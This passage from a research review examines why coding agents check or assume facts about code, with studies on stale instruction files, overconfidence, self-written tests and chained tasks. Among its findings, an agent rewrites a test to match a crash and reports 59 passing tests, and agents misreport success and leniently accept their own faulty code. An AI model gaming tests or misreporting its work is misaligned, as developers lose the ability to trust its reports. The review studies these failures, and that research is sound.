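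Human and agent effort are also hard to measure on the same scale. Estimates collected in *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) suggest that developers spend 52–70% of their time understanding existing code, and exploring and reading made up about half of Claude Opus 4.8's actions. These shares aren't equivalent, because one action can instantly print 800 lines that a person would need many minutes to read.

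This speed removes one of the main reasons people read selectively, and an agent can run a small experiment without the tedium that puts people off debuggers. But everything the agent reads takes up space in its context window, and a detail such as a 60-second limit can easily be lost when the scaffold condenses a long session.

Trajectories may also miss some of what a model has worked out. Silva and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict whether the code passed its tests at a given moment. The best scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the activations carried some information about correctness that the tool calls may not show. An agent with no test run in its trajectory may therefore have some basis for its edit, but it has not checked the edit, because nothing it did could have shown the edit to be wrong.

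An agent may remember nothing between sessions, in which case it cannot build up knowledge of a program over several tasks as Corritore and Wiedenbeck's programmers did. The instruction files and working notes that Gao and Chen observed can partly replace that memory. Agents consulted working notes 382 times and wrote them 367 times. However, a note may record a conclusion without the evidence for it. A note saying that `get_balance` reads the ledger would save the next session a search, but if the agent wrote it without opening the function, the note would also pass on any mistake.

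## What decides whether an agent checks or assumes?

Opening `get_balance` takes one tool call, but an agent that opened everything its edit depends on would never finish. A check is worth making when the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

- *p* is the chance that the belief is false.
- *d* is the chance that the check reveals this, if the belief is false.
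- *L* is the cost of acting on the belief if it is false.
- *c* is the cost of the check, in the same units as *L*.

Suppose a belief has a 5% chance of being false, and a check that takes two tool calls would expose the error 80% of the time. If acting on the false belief would lead to 40 tool calls of rework, the check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 = 1.6 calls on average. That is less than the two calls it takes, so skipping it is rational. If the error would lead to 200 calls of rework, the check saves 8 on average and the agent should make it. The check breaks even at 50 calls of rework.

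The rule considers one belief and one check at a time, but reading one function can check several beliefs at once. It also assumes that an agent that finds the error avoids the whole loss. The rule explains why some checks are worthless however much is at stake. For example, the single call to `get_balance` on a quiet test account had a *d* of zero for the belief that the balance is always current.

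*Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) builds a fuller version of this reasoning into a controller, a program that decides what a coding agent does next. It draws on Abraham Wald's 1940s work on when to stop collecting evidence and Ronald Howard's 1960s work on the value of information. The controller estimates the chance that the agent's latest code is right and updates the estimate after each quick test. Suppose the estimate is 50%, and a quick test passes 90% of correct code and 30% of broken code. After a pass, the estimate rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. The controller then compares the expected value of running another quick test, rewriting the code, and running the full test suite.

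Across six models and nine benchmarks, this weighing helped most when the full suite took a lot of resources to run and the lighter tests were informative but imperfect. When the full suite took few resources, or the code was probably right already, simple policies such as always running the full suite worked better. Running it made sense even for code that was probably right because, in this set-up, the controller earned its reward only by submitting code to the full suite.

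Checking everything can greatly increase cost while barely improving results. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), an agent proposed five candidates for each action and a verifier chose among them. With the verifier, the agent solved 76.0% of its tasks, up from 75.5% without it, at 2.32 times the cost.

### Misjudged risks and other people's losses

An agent needs reasonable estimates to apply the rule. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested this with a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The player can guess a box or look inside one first, but each look shrinks the prize. A small model, Qwen3-8B, followed the best strategy in 94% of games when its prompt gave the probability that each box held the prize, and in 23% when it did not. No player could work out the best strategy without those probabilities, so the 23% is not strong evidence that the model reasons poorly.

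In their coding task, the model had to load a data file whose name hinted at its format, such as whether commas or semicolons separated the values. It could test the format first or run its code straight away, and the researchers varied the penalty for each. Without explicit estimates of the likely format, the model always tested first regardless of the penalties, even after training on the task. When a separate predictor supplied estimates based on the file names, the model began to vary its choice with the penalties. This suggests that the model could weigh the penalties against the risk of assuming the wrong format, but did not estimate that risk itself.

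Larger models also underestimate the risk that their patches will fail. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents how likely it was that a patch written by the same model would solve its task. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but its actual success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. Asking the agents to look for bugs instead of judging whether the patch was correct reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

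How much an error in *p* matters depends on its size. Before starting work, Gemini estimated its chance of success at 99% on average. If we treat "this patch will work" as the belief, and keep *d* at 0.8 and *c* at two calls, an agent with that estimate should check only if failure would waste more than 250 calls. At the true failure rate of 78%, checking is worthwhile once failure would waste more than about three. GPT's error raises this threshold only from about four calls to about nine. Kaddour and colleagues did not test whether overconfident agents check less.

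Agents' confidence may also be a poor guide to whether they should open a function, because they usually have to decide well before the end of a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents' earlier confidence in long tasks did not predict failure. Compared with the average over the first 70% of the run, confidence at the last step was 15 points higher in successful runs and 6 points lower in unsuccessful ones.

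Finally, an agent may not bear *L* at all. If the billing agent lets customers overspend, the company loses the money, long after the agent's session has ended. Unless its training penalised such mistakes, nothing makes the agent treat the company's loss as its own.

### Whether the task needs the information

An agent has to act on some claims to do its task, and can ignore others. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three outdated lines from the instruction files of real open-source projects. Each line had been correct until the project moved some of its files. One gave a command for running tests, another a procedure for adding a component, and the third the location of a piece of code. In 732 sessions, the researchers asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both running in Claude Code, to fix 22 small bugs with the line left outdated,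 corrected or removed.

With the outdated lines in place, agents used the old test path in 78 of 80 runs, the old folder from the procedure in 55 of 80, and the old code location in none of 84. When the researchers corrected the line, no agent used an old path, so the outdated text clearly affected which paths agents used. Removing the line was less reliable than correcting it, because agents still guessed the old folder from the structure of the code in 20 of the 80 procedure runs.

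Mehtiyev and colleagues attribute the differences to what each task required. Every fix in the test command case ended with running the tests, while no task in the location case needed the file that the outdated line mentioned. In the procedure case, the wording of the bug report seemed to matter. Agents used the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the report described only the general area of the problem, but in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function.

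That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it from other differences between the cases. The three lines came from different projects, gave different kinds of guidance and were paired with different tasks, and the two kinds of bug report described different bugs. We know that an outdated line can mislead an agent, but we are only inferring the role of need from comparing cases.

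Following an instruction without checking it first was often reasonable by the rule above. Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run with the outdated test command than with the corrected one (7.8 against 5.8). Looking for the test folder first would have taken one call, and even if one such command in five were outdated, it would save only 0.4 calls on average. Running the command was also a quick way to find out whether it worked, provided the agent noticed the result.

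The old folder no longer existed, so the command ran no tests and ended with an error. The error was easy to miss because agents had passed the command's output through a second program, such as `tail`, which prints only the last few lines. The shell then reported that `tail` had succeeded, so Claude Code recorded a success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the fix ran no tests. The output showed that no tests had run, and Sonnet then ran the right tests in all 19. Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had.

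No agent repaired an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, only 21 mentioned the problem in the final report, and none suggested correcting the line. Leaving the file alone was defensible, because the developers had asked only for a bug fix. We would also expect this from an agent that doesn't benefit from the repair, since changing one line would save work in later sessions but not in the current one.

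### Which source has authority

An agent can check a claim, find that the code contradicts it, and follow the claim anyway. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the conventions in the instruction file differed from those in the existing code. For example, the instruction might be to report progress with `print`, while every existing module used a logging library. The researchers then had Claude Code (running Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Sol) add a feature to each project.

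The new code followed the instruction file in 90.1% of 720 choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final report in 79 of 80 runs, but most of its choices in those runs still followed the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu repeated the runs after adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file. It told the agent to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagreed, and to report every inconsistency it found. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting existing code, and both agents reported conflicts in every run.

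Their explanation is that instructions have more authority than code. The scaffold puts the instruction file into the prompt as an instruction, while code arrives as the output of a tool call. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that a command hidden in a web page or file cannot take control of the agent. The added sentence is also an instruction, and it permits the agent to follow the code.

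The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't fully test it, because Xu and Wu changed only whether the extra sentence was present. A direct test would also present the same outdated line as tool output and check whether it still influenced the agent. The 90.1% can't be treated simply as an error rate, because "Use `print`" could be a new policy that the older modules don't yet follow, and an agent can't always tell a new policy from an old one. In these projects the file was outdated rather than the code, but the feature request contained nothing to indicate this.

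Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had found the same preference earlier in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. When a written coding standard contradicted working code, agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when it called for worse practices, such as storing money in a form that introduces rounding errors. In another comparison, agents wrote the better version 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% with only the code as a guide, and never with a bad standard, so an outdated standard was worse than none. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, the form of the text or the order of reading explains the preference.

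Xu and Wu found one hint that stakes matter too. Claude Code followed the instruction file in fewer than half of its choices about how to store money and how to handle configuration, two of the 16 kinds of convention they studied. Mistakes with money can be costly, so a larger *L* might explain part of this, but the researchers did not test why these two differed.

### Budget and prior knowledge

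Agents should check less when checking takes more effort. Zhuo and Liu tested this with Ada, an agent that can read a program but cannot run or change it. Ada had to explain how a program works, for instance by tracing how it implements a feature. They ran Ada with four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and gave each model four kinds of task on six programs.

The researchers varied Ada's prompt. The budget-pressure version told Ada to finish within 12 turns and repeatedly reminded it to reach a conclusion. The prior-suppression version told Ada to treat anything it already knew about the program as a weak hunch and to rely on evidence from the code. The researchers also ran unrestricted and combined versions, which brought the number of trajectories to 384. Another 24 trajectories tested coaching. A panel of models read GPT-4.1's trajectory as it worked, and a coach passed on their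 criticism or refused to let GPT-4.1 finish.

Language models scored each trajectory from 0 to 1 on how much it relied on code the agent had read (grounding) and on how well the agent judged when to stop.

| Condition | Reading | Grounding | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget pressure | Fewer turns, files and lines for all four models | Little change | Earlier, with the stopping score down from 0.715 to 0.633 |
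| Prior suppression | Almost unchanged | Slightly lower when drawing conclusions, little change when choosing what to read | After about the same amount of reading |
| Coaching (GPT-4.1 only) | 2.5 times as many turns and 3.4 times as many files | Typical score for conclusions down from about 0.9 to 0.68 | Much later, with a similar stopping score |

The budget reduced reading by about the same amount with or without prior suppression. Under the budget, Ada concentrated on fewer files, and most of the models spent more time on each turn. Some of that extra time may have been delay at the model provider.

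The relevance of Ada's answers hardly changed, which suggests that much of the reading it cut had added little. But a good general explanation leaves out many details that an edit depends on. For example, Ada could describe the billing service well without mentioning the 60-second cache. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent could safely read as little before changing the program.

Ding and colleagues' model ignored prices, while Ada responded to its budget, perhaps because Ada's prompt explicitly told it to wrap up and it could follow that instruction without weighing the value of another look.

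Telling an agent to distrust its memory seems to help little. The prior suppression prompt called for evidence but barely changed where Ada looked. Mohammadi and colleagues found that a model's memory can override information it has been given. They renamed parts of a real library's interface and checked which names models used. Models used the new names correctly 30% of the time when five parts were renamed, and 18% when ten or more were. They often mixed old and new names in the same file. This resembles the influence of familiar names in the renaming experiments, although here the model remembered a whole library.

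Coaching shows that more reading doesn't guarantee better use of evidence. GPT-4.1's coached runs began much like its ordinary ones, but in the extra time the model repeatedly tried to finish, the coach refused, and the model did less close reading. The coach also merged several critics' comments into one message, which may have hidden the most useful ones. A better coach might have helped, and the result covers only one older model.

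The other Ada results also need some caution because each combination of model, program, task and prompt was run only once, and language models did the scoring. The fall in reading under budget pressure is the firmest result, since it comes from direct counts and appeared in all four models.

### Recognising a need without acting on it

An agent might skip a check even when its model contains information indicating that it needs one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, looked for this in four small models with three to eight billion parameters. The models could use a calculator for arithmetic problems and a search tool for factual questions.

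The researchers had each model attempt every question ten times without tools. If a model failed a question even once, they counted the tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model used it. The models' choices were wrong by this standard in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Llama-3.2-3B failed to use a calculator it needed in 39.0% of problems, while Qwen3-8B used one unnecessarily in 38.2%.

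Cheng and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether it needed the tool. For most wrong choices in the two models they traced in detail, the classifier had predicted the need correctly but the model did the opposite. When they used the classifier's prediction to force or block the tool call, Qwen3-8B's wrong choices on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. Improvements on factual questions were smaller.

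The researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap". The experiment shows that the activations contain useful information about need, and that acting on it leads to better choices. It doesn't show that the model used that information as a judgement about its own limits, because the researchers trained the classifier to find it, and activations can contain information that has little effect on a model's decisions.

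The models were also small, and none of the tasks involved code. Claude Code's behaviour in Xu and Wu's experiment looks similar, since it reported the conflict and still followed the file. But it had already checked, and it had an instruction to follow. A closer comparison would be an agent that writes "I should confirm what `get_balance` returns" and then edits without opening the function. Trajectories could show how often this happens, but none of these studies counted such cases.

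### Habit

Agents may also check out of habit. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation whether a task was simple or complex, while weak agents spent 12% to 19%. This suggests a habit, although the same share of a longer run on a complex task still means more checks. The evidence is again correlational.

Some differences in behavior are clearly tied to the model. Mohammadi and colleagues withheld every fact that a task required and recorded whether the agent said it was blocked. In Claude Code, Opus said it was blocked in all eight trials, Fable in six, Sonnet in two and Haiku in one. GPT-5 in Codex never did, and produced a confident but wrong edit each time. The four Claude models used the same scaffold, so it can't explain the differences between them. Scaffolds and reasoning effort do affect other parts of agents' work.

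Agents also run checks that are very unlikely to reveal anything new. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,200 trajectories from four combinations of scaffold and model. In 49.67% to 83% of tasks, agents reran the same tests without having changed their patch. In one Django task, Claude Code ran a test incorrectly eight times and got the same error each time. Saving effort therefore does not fully explain why agents skip other checks.

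Hu and colleagues also count it as waste when an agent reads code it has already retrieved, which happened in 64% to 92% of tasks. Some of this reading was probably sensible, because in about half of the cases in Claude Code, a subagent had read the code and returned only a summary. Opening the code let the main agent check that summary.

### Ranking the causes

The table ranks the possible causes by how directly researchers tested them, how large and consistent the effects were, and whether the tasks involved code. These studies did not measure how much each cause matters in everyday work, so the ranking doesn't reflect that.

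| Rank | Possible cause | Main evidence | Shown by experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written instructions outranking code | Xu and Wu; Mohammadi and colleagues | Yes, for the preference and its reversal. The explanation based on how models receive instructions still needs a direct test. |
| 2 | A limited budget | Zhuo and Liu | Yes, for the amount of reading. The effect on edits is unknown. |
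| 3 | The needs of the task | Mehtiyev and colleagues | Partly. The experiment shows that outdated lines mislead agents, but the link with need is correlational. |
| 4 | Prior knowledge | Mohammadi and colleagues | Partly. Models fall back on remembered names, but this doesn't show that they read less. |
| 5 | Failure to act on a recognised need | Cheng and colleagues | Yes, but only in small models without coding tasks. |
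| 6 | A model's habits | Mehtiyev and Assunção; Mohammadi and colleagues | No. Agents differ consistently, but the evidence is correlational. |
| 7 | Overconfidence | Kaddour and colleagues | No. Researchers measured the overconfidence but not its effect on checking. |

The best-supported cause mostly concerns what an agent does after it reads the code. In Xu and Wu's projects, Claude Code opened the relevant files and saw the conflict, so reading more would not have changed much. There is weaker evidence about why an agent doesn't read the code at all, as when the billing agent never opens `get_balance`.

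The table omits the size of the possible loss because none of these experiments varied it while keeping the coding task the same. Under the rule, an agent should be more willing to read `get_balance` before blocking a payment than before printing a statement, but it is unknown whether agents do this.

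## Does it count as checking when an agent tests its own work?

Suppose the billing agent has judged `get_balance` by its name and added the faulty guard. It then writes a test that uses the real function instead of a stub:

```python
def test_refuses_overdraft():
    account = make_account(balance=100)
    with pytest.raises(InsufficientFunds):
        charge(account, 150)
```

The test opens an account with 100 dollars, attempts a charge of 150, and passes if the service refuses. It does pass, so the agent has checked that the guard exists and compares the two amounts the right way round. But it has learned nothing about the cache, because a new account's stored balance matches its true one. Another test would have exposed the mistake:

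```python
def test_refuses_second_charge():
    account = make_account(balance=100)
    charge(account, 80)
    with pytest.raises(InsufficientFunds):
        charge(account, 50)
```

Here the second charge goes through on the stored balance of 100, and the test fails. The agent might write this test by luck. But if it believes the balance is always current, it has little reason to write it, because both tests would seem to it to exercise the same comparison.

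In a shared error, the same misunderstanding shapes both the change and the test, so the test passes despite the mistake. The first test can't expose the false belief about the balance, however often the agent runs it, and neither can the single call to `get_balance` on a quiet account.

### Tests that take their answers from the code

A shared error can also put the wrong expected result into a test. The agent might write the second test and see it fail, then print the balance after the first charge and get 100. If it concludes that charges settle later, it may change the test to expect the second charge to succeed. The test would then fail once somebody fixed the bug.

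*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) describes a similar case in pyflwdir, a Python library for river data. An agent wrote a test that expected a `ValueError` when inputs were missing, and the source contained a guard meant to raise one. When the agent ran the test, the code later crashed with a `TypeError` when it tried to subtract one missing value from another. The agent changed the test to require the `TypeError`, and its final report showed 59 passing tests.

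Researchers noticed this tendency before agents became common. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a model was worse at recognising correct assertions when shown buggy code. It rejected one correct assertion because the buggy method returned −2.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often tests written by a model enforce faulty behavior. They planted faults in 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had a model write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so fixing the fault would make them fail. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions.

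The set-up made protective tests more likely because the model saw the code but no separate statement of what the code should do, and it revised each test until the test passed or six turns ran out. An agent with a bug report has more information about the intended behavior. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote expected results from plain-language requirements without seeing the code, and their results agreed with the requirements more than with the program. That study covered only ten bugs, but it suggests that the source of the expected result matters.

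An agent's tests may miss a mistake in its code more often than they enforce one. *TDD-Agent* (2026) studied an agent that revises its code and tests together. In most of the agent's failures, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the hidden ones. In fewer than 10% of failures, the agent had changed correct code to fit a wrong test or dropped a valid test to fit wrong code.

### How often agents write tests, and what the tests contain

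In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The scaffold's prompt recommended testing edge cases but left the decision to the model. The researchers then reran four of the models with a prompt that either asked for a new test file or told the model not to write one.

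| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved | New instruction | Tasks solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 372 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 371 | Write tests | 366 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 359 | Write tests | 359 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 317 | Don't write tests | 304 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 305 | – | – |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 300 | Don't write tests | 291 |

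GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it solved more tasks than three models that nearly always did. When it was told to write tests, it wrote a test file where it had previously written none on 93.2% of the 500 tasks. It solved 27 tasks it had failed before, failed 27 it had solved, and produced 19.8% more output. When Kimi K2 Thinking was told not to write tests, it read 49.0% fewer tokens (pieces of text) and solved 13 fewer tasks.

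None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the tests were useless. For Kimi, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The experiment suggests that writing new test files adds little on these tasks. It did not measure the value of running code, because a model that obeyed the instruction could still run the project's existing tests or try a few lines of code at the command line.

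Many of these files were not tests in the strict sense. An assertion raises an error if a condition is false, while a print statement shows a value and leaves the agent to judge it. On the tasks it solved with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and five assertions. Prints outnumbered assertions for all five models that wrote enough tests to analyse. More than half of each model's assertions required one exact value.

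Printing has an advantage when the agent has misunderstood the code, because the agent doesn't have to decide on the right answer in advance. It might notice its mistake when it sees a balance of 100 after a charge of 80. But if it overlooks the number, no failed test will alert it.

A test that contains assertions can also fail to check what the code does. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for `handle_mail_rule`, a function in the document manager paperless-ngx. The researchers replaced the whole function with `return 0`, and the test still passed. The test covered a case in which the function had nothing to do, so it expected a result of 0 and an unchanged mailbox.

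Agents' tests look respectable if judged only by their form. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) compared test files from agents' and people's contributions to open-source projects. They classed 85.37% of the agents' assertions as strong, against 88.1% of the human ones, and found that the agents' tests covered a wider variety of edge cases. But they classed assertions by how they were written, so an assertion that a result equals 0 counts as strong whether or not 0 is correct. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents added mocks (stand-ins like the billing agent's stub) at a higher rate than other contributors to the same projects, 36% against 28%.

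### Twenty requests in a row

A mistake that an agent's own tests miss can affect more than one task, because in ordinary development the next change builds on it. Cuadron and Gupta designed BOBA-Bench to measure what happens when changes build on earlier mistakes. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests, each based on changes the developers had made. A model wrote each request from the developers' tests, which the agent never saw.

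The agent receives one request at a time, in a new conversation, and works on whatever code its earlier attempts left behind. After each submission, a grader runs the hidden tests for that request and all the earlier ones, but tells the agent nothing. Ten agents attempted every chain eight times. The main results measure three different things:

- Agents completed an average of 95% of requests taken singly, starting from human-written code.
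- They completed 66% to 84% of the requests within chains, depending on the agent. An earlier failure that the agent has not repaired also counts against later requests, so one miss can lower this figure several times.
- They completed an average of 51% of whole chains, meaning that every hidden test passed after request 20. Claude Opus 5.5 managed 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 managed 39%.

Part of the drop occurs because the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of requests. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each request would get all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>), even if no mistake affected the next request. In 39% of actual attempts, the agent got every request right the first time and never broke a working test. Agents could later repair their mistakes, but only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed ever passed again.

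The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed their own hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% of all submissions, so a passing run did very little to predict whether a submission was right. But these figures count only the mistakes that remained, and testing may have helped the agents fix many others after earlier runs failed.

In one failure, the same false belief determined both what the agent changed and what it tested. GPT-5.6 was working on cleo, a library for command-line programs. Request 8 had added three decorators, short labels that a programmer places above a function. Two of them each registered the function as a command when used alone. Request 9, which began a new conversation, asked for all three to work together on one function. The agent saw that the decorators came from the latest commit and concluded, "There was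 no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote them so that those two no longer registered anything when used alone. Its checks used the decorators together, all 41 application tests in the project passed, and it submitted the work. Two hidden tests from request 8 then failed.

### Who wrote the code, and whether anyone verified it

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether agents do badly on chains because they write code that is hard to build on. They gave agents the same next request on two versions of a project, one written by the developers and one by the agent itself. Both versions had passed all the hidden tests so far. Success on the agent's own code was only about one point lower on average, with differences from −3.6 to +0.8 points across 11 models. Agent-written code was therefore nearly as good a base as human code, provided that it had been verified.

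Unverified mistakes mattered far more. In a separate experiment, five models continued after a silent miss as if nothing were wrong. They failed the next request's own tests about 18 points more often than after a verified success. Requests that follow a miss may simply be harder, so the researchers had three of the models attempt the same requests from the developers' correct code:

| Model | Failures from the developers' code | Failures after the model's own silent miss |
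|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

Difficulty explains about half of the original gap for Fable 5, some of it for Astra and none for Kimi. The remaining gap for Fable 5 could be due to chance. Overall, Cuadron and Gupta estimate that the effect about doubles the number of failures.

A miss could cause later requests to fail. Suppose the next request asks the billing service to e-mail customers whenever it refuses a charge. The new e-mail code may be correct, but the faulty guard lets the second charge through, so no e-mail goes out and the new test fails. About 73% of the later requests in BOBA-Bench used a function, class or module that an earlier request had introduced. Direct reuse can't be the whole explanation, though, because a gap of 14 to 26 points remained when the next request did not touch the code of the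 missed one, although those estimates are imprecise.

Forgetting is not the whole explanation either. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept each agent in one continuous session while it extended a feature over 2 to 10 stages. Agents passed the tests of the next stage's new behaviour in 70.2% of cases after succeeding at a stage, compared with 22.6% after failing one. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

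### Asking an agent to judge finished code

A second agent may not catch what the first one missed. Cuadron and Gupta collected 1,090 wrong implementations from their ten models and paired each with a correct one by the same model for the same request. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations and could write and run its own tests. On average, the verdicts were right only 53% of the time.

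Seven of the reviewers, including the four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Each GPT model also accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. Shared error would produce this gap, but the GPT models also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations, so some of the gap may come from general leniency towards familiar code.

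Tests written without seeing the code were also unreliable. When four models wrote tests from the request alone, only 30% to 56% of the test suites passed on the developers' correct implementation. Even a test written independently of the code can be based on a misunderstanding of the request.

### One message after each failure

Cuadron and Gupta then tried supplying the missing verification from outside. Whenever a request failed, they told the agent that verification had failed and asked it to fix the work, without saying what was wrong. The agent had one attempt at a repair before the next request.

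Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The ten gains ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points, and seven were statistically significant. In the experiment on silent misses, agents that succeeded at the repair failed the next request no more often than after a verified success. However, the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point rose by 3 to 9 points. The researchers attribute this to the repair taking place in a new conversation, where the agent had to work out the code again before fixing it.

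When the message named the failing tests, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its misses in one round, compared with 16.8% after the bare message. Repeating the bare message for four rounds raised the 16.8% only to 28.8%.

The experiment shows how much reliable verification helps, but not how much a real team would gain, since few teams have a hidden test for every request. The grader was also imperfect, so some silent misses were not the agent's mistake. When a second model re-examined the disputed failures, it attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests to a hidden test that was stricter than the request or contradicted it.

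### Tests that start from a reported bug

An agent can get some independent evidence without a hidden grader. A reproduction test recreates a reported bug, so it should fail before the fix and pass afterwards. Suppose a customer complains that an account with $100 accepted an $80 charge and then a $50 charge seconds later. The test `test_refuses_second_charge` repeats those steps. It fails while the faulty guard is in place, regardless of what the agent assumes about `get_balance`, because the steps and the expected result come from the customer.

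*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that tests that reproduce the reported bug keep agents from producing plausible but wrong fixes. Bug reports often come without these tests, so the agent has to write them. In *ReProAgent* (2026), two existing repair systems got better results when they used reproduction tests that an agent had generated.

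The failure before the fix is useful evidence, but it isn't enough. The original billing request was for a new feature, and the service had no guard before the edit, so `test_refuses_overdraft` would also have failed before the edit and passed after it, without touching the cache. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related point about Agentless, a system that keeps a reproduction script only if it fails on the unfixed code. This check shows that the script fails, but not that it fails for the reported reason.

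Reports also leave gaps that the agent has to fill. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that more than 70% of problem reports lack essentials such as steps to reproduce the problem or criteria for a fix. In a Django task about compressed files, the report did not name the encoding that Python assigns to `.Z` files. The agent assumed it was "Z", and its fix was wrong. The encoding is "compress", as a single call to `mimetypes.guess_type` would have shown. A test based on the same assumption would have repeated the mistake.

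In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often generated tests that reproduce a problem can also verify a fix. They ran the tests against 82,579 candidate fixes for 619 tasks. The best set-up reproduced the problem on 59.29% of tasks, but its tests also accepted the correct fixes and rejected the incorrect ones on only 9.21% of tasks.

Poor tests can make an agent less likely to solve a task. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent wrote the tests and another repaired the code. Without those tests, the repair agent solved 61.2% of tasks. Tests from a weaker model lowered this to 57.3%, while tests from GPT-5.6 raised it to 65.3%. Giving the two jobs to separate agents was therefore not enough by itself to improve the results.

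### Tests that people had already written

A project's existing tests are more independent of the agent's beliefs, because people wrote them before the agent started work. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) describes a Django bug that affected queries spanning several levels of related records. The agent's first patch disabled a piece of code in every case, which fixed the bug but broke single-level queries. An existing test failed, which led the agent to a patch that treated single-level and multi-level queries differently.

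BOBA-Bench gives a rough measure of the benefit. GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 had success rates 4 to 5 points higher on the next request when the project contained the developers' tests for earlier requests. Some of the gain may have come from reading the tests, which also revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on.

Old tests check old behaviour, so they can't show whether a new feature is right, and they can be out of date. In another BOBA-Bench chain, Fable 5 found two failing tests that predated the first request. It changed the code to make them pass and reported that all 87 tests passed. The developers had since rewritten those two tests, and Fable 5's change broke what it had correctly built two requests earlier.

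### When a test is a real check

An agent can check some beliefs by testing its own work. To check a belief about existing code, a test must run that code in a case where the result would differ if the belief were false. The expected result must also come from a source other than the belief or the code in question, such as the user's request, a bug report or the ledger. The billing agent's stub never runs `get_balance`. `test_refuses_overdraft` runs it, but in a case where the cache makes no difference. If the agent writes a test that expects 100 after a charge of 80 because the function returned 100, it has taken the expected result from the code. `test_refuses_second_charge` avoids all three problems.

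When a test fails, the agent must also consider whether the code or the test is wrong. The agent that worked on pyflwdir had a good test until it changed the error the test expected.

*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends breaking the code on purpose to see whether the tests fail, especially when one agent has written both. This would have exposed the empty test of `handle_mail_rule`, but it might not help the billing agent. If that agent deleted its guard, `test_refuses_overdraft` would fail as it should, and the agent still wouldn't learn about the cache. To expose the problem this way, it would have to replace `get_balance` with a version that returned an old balance. If it already suspected that `get_balance` could do that, it would do better to read the function, which is only eight lines long.

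## How can unverified assumptions be measured?

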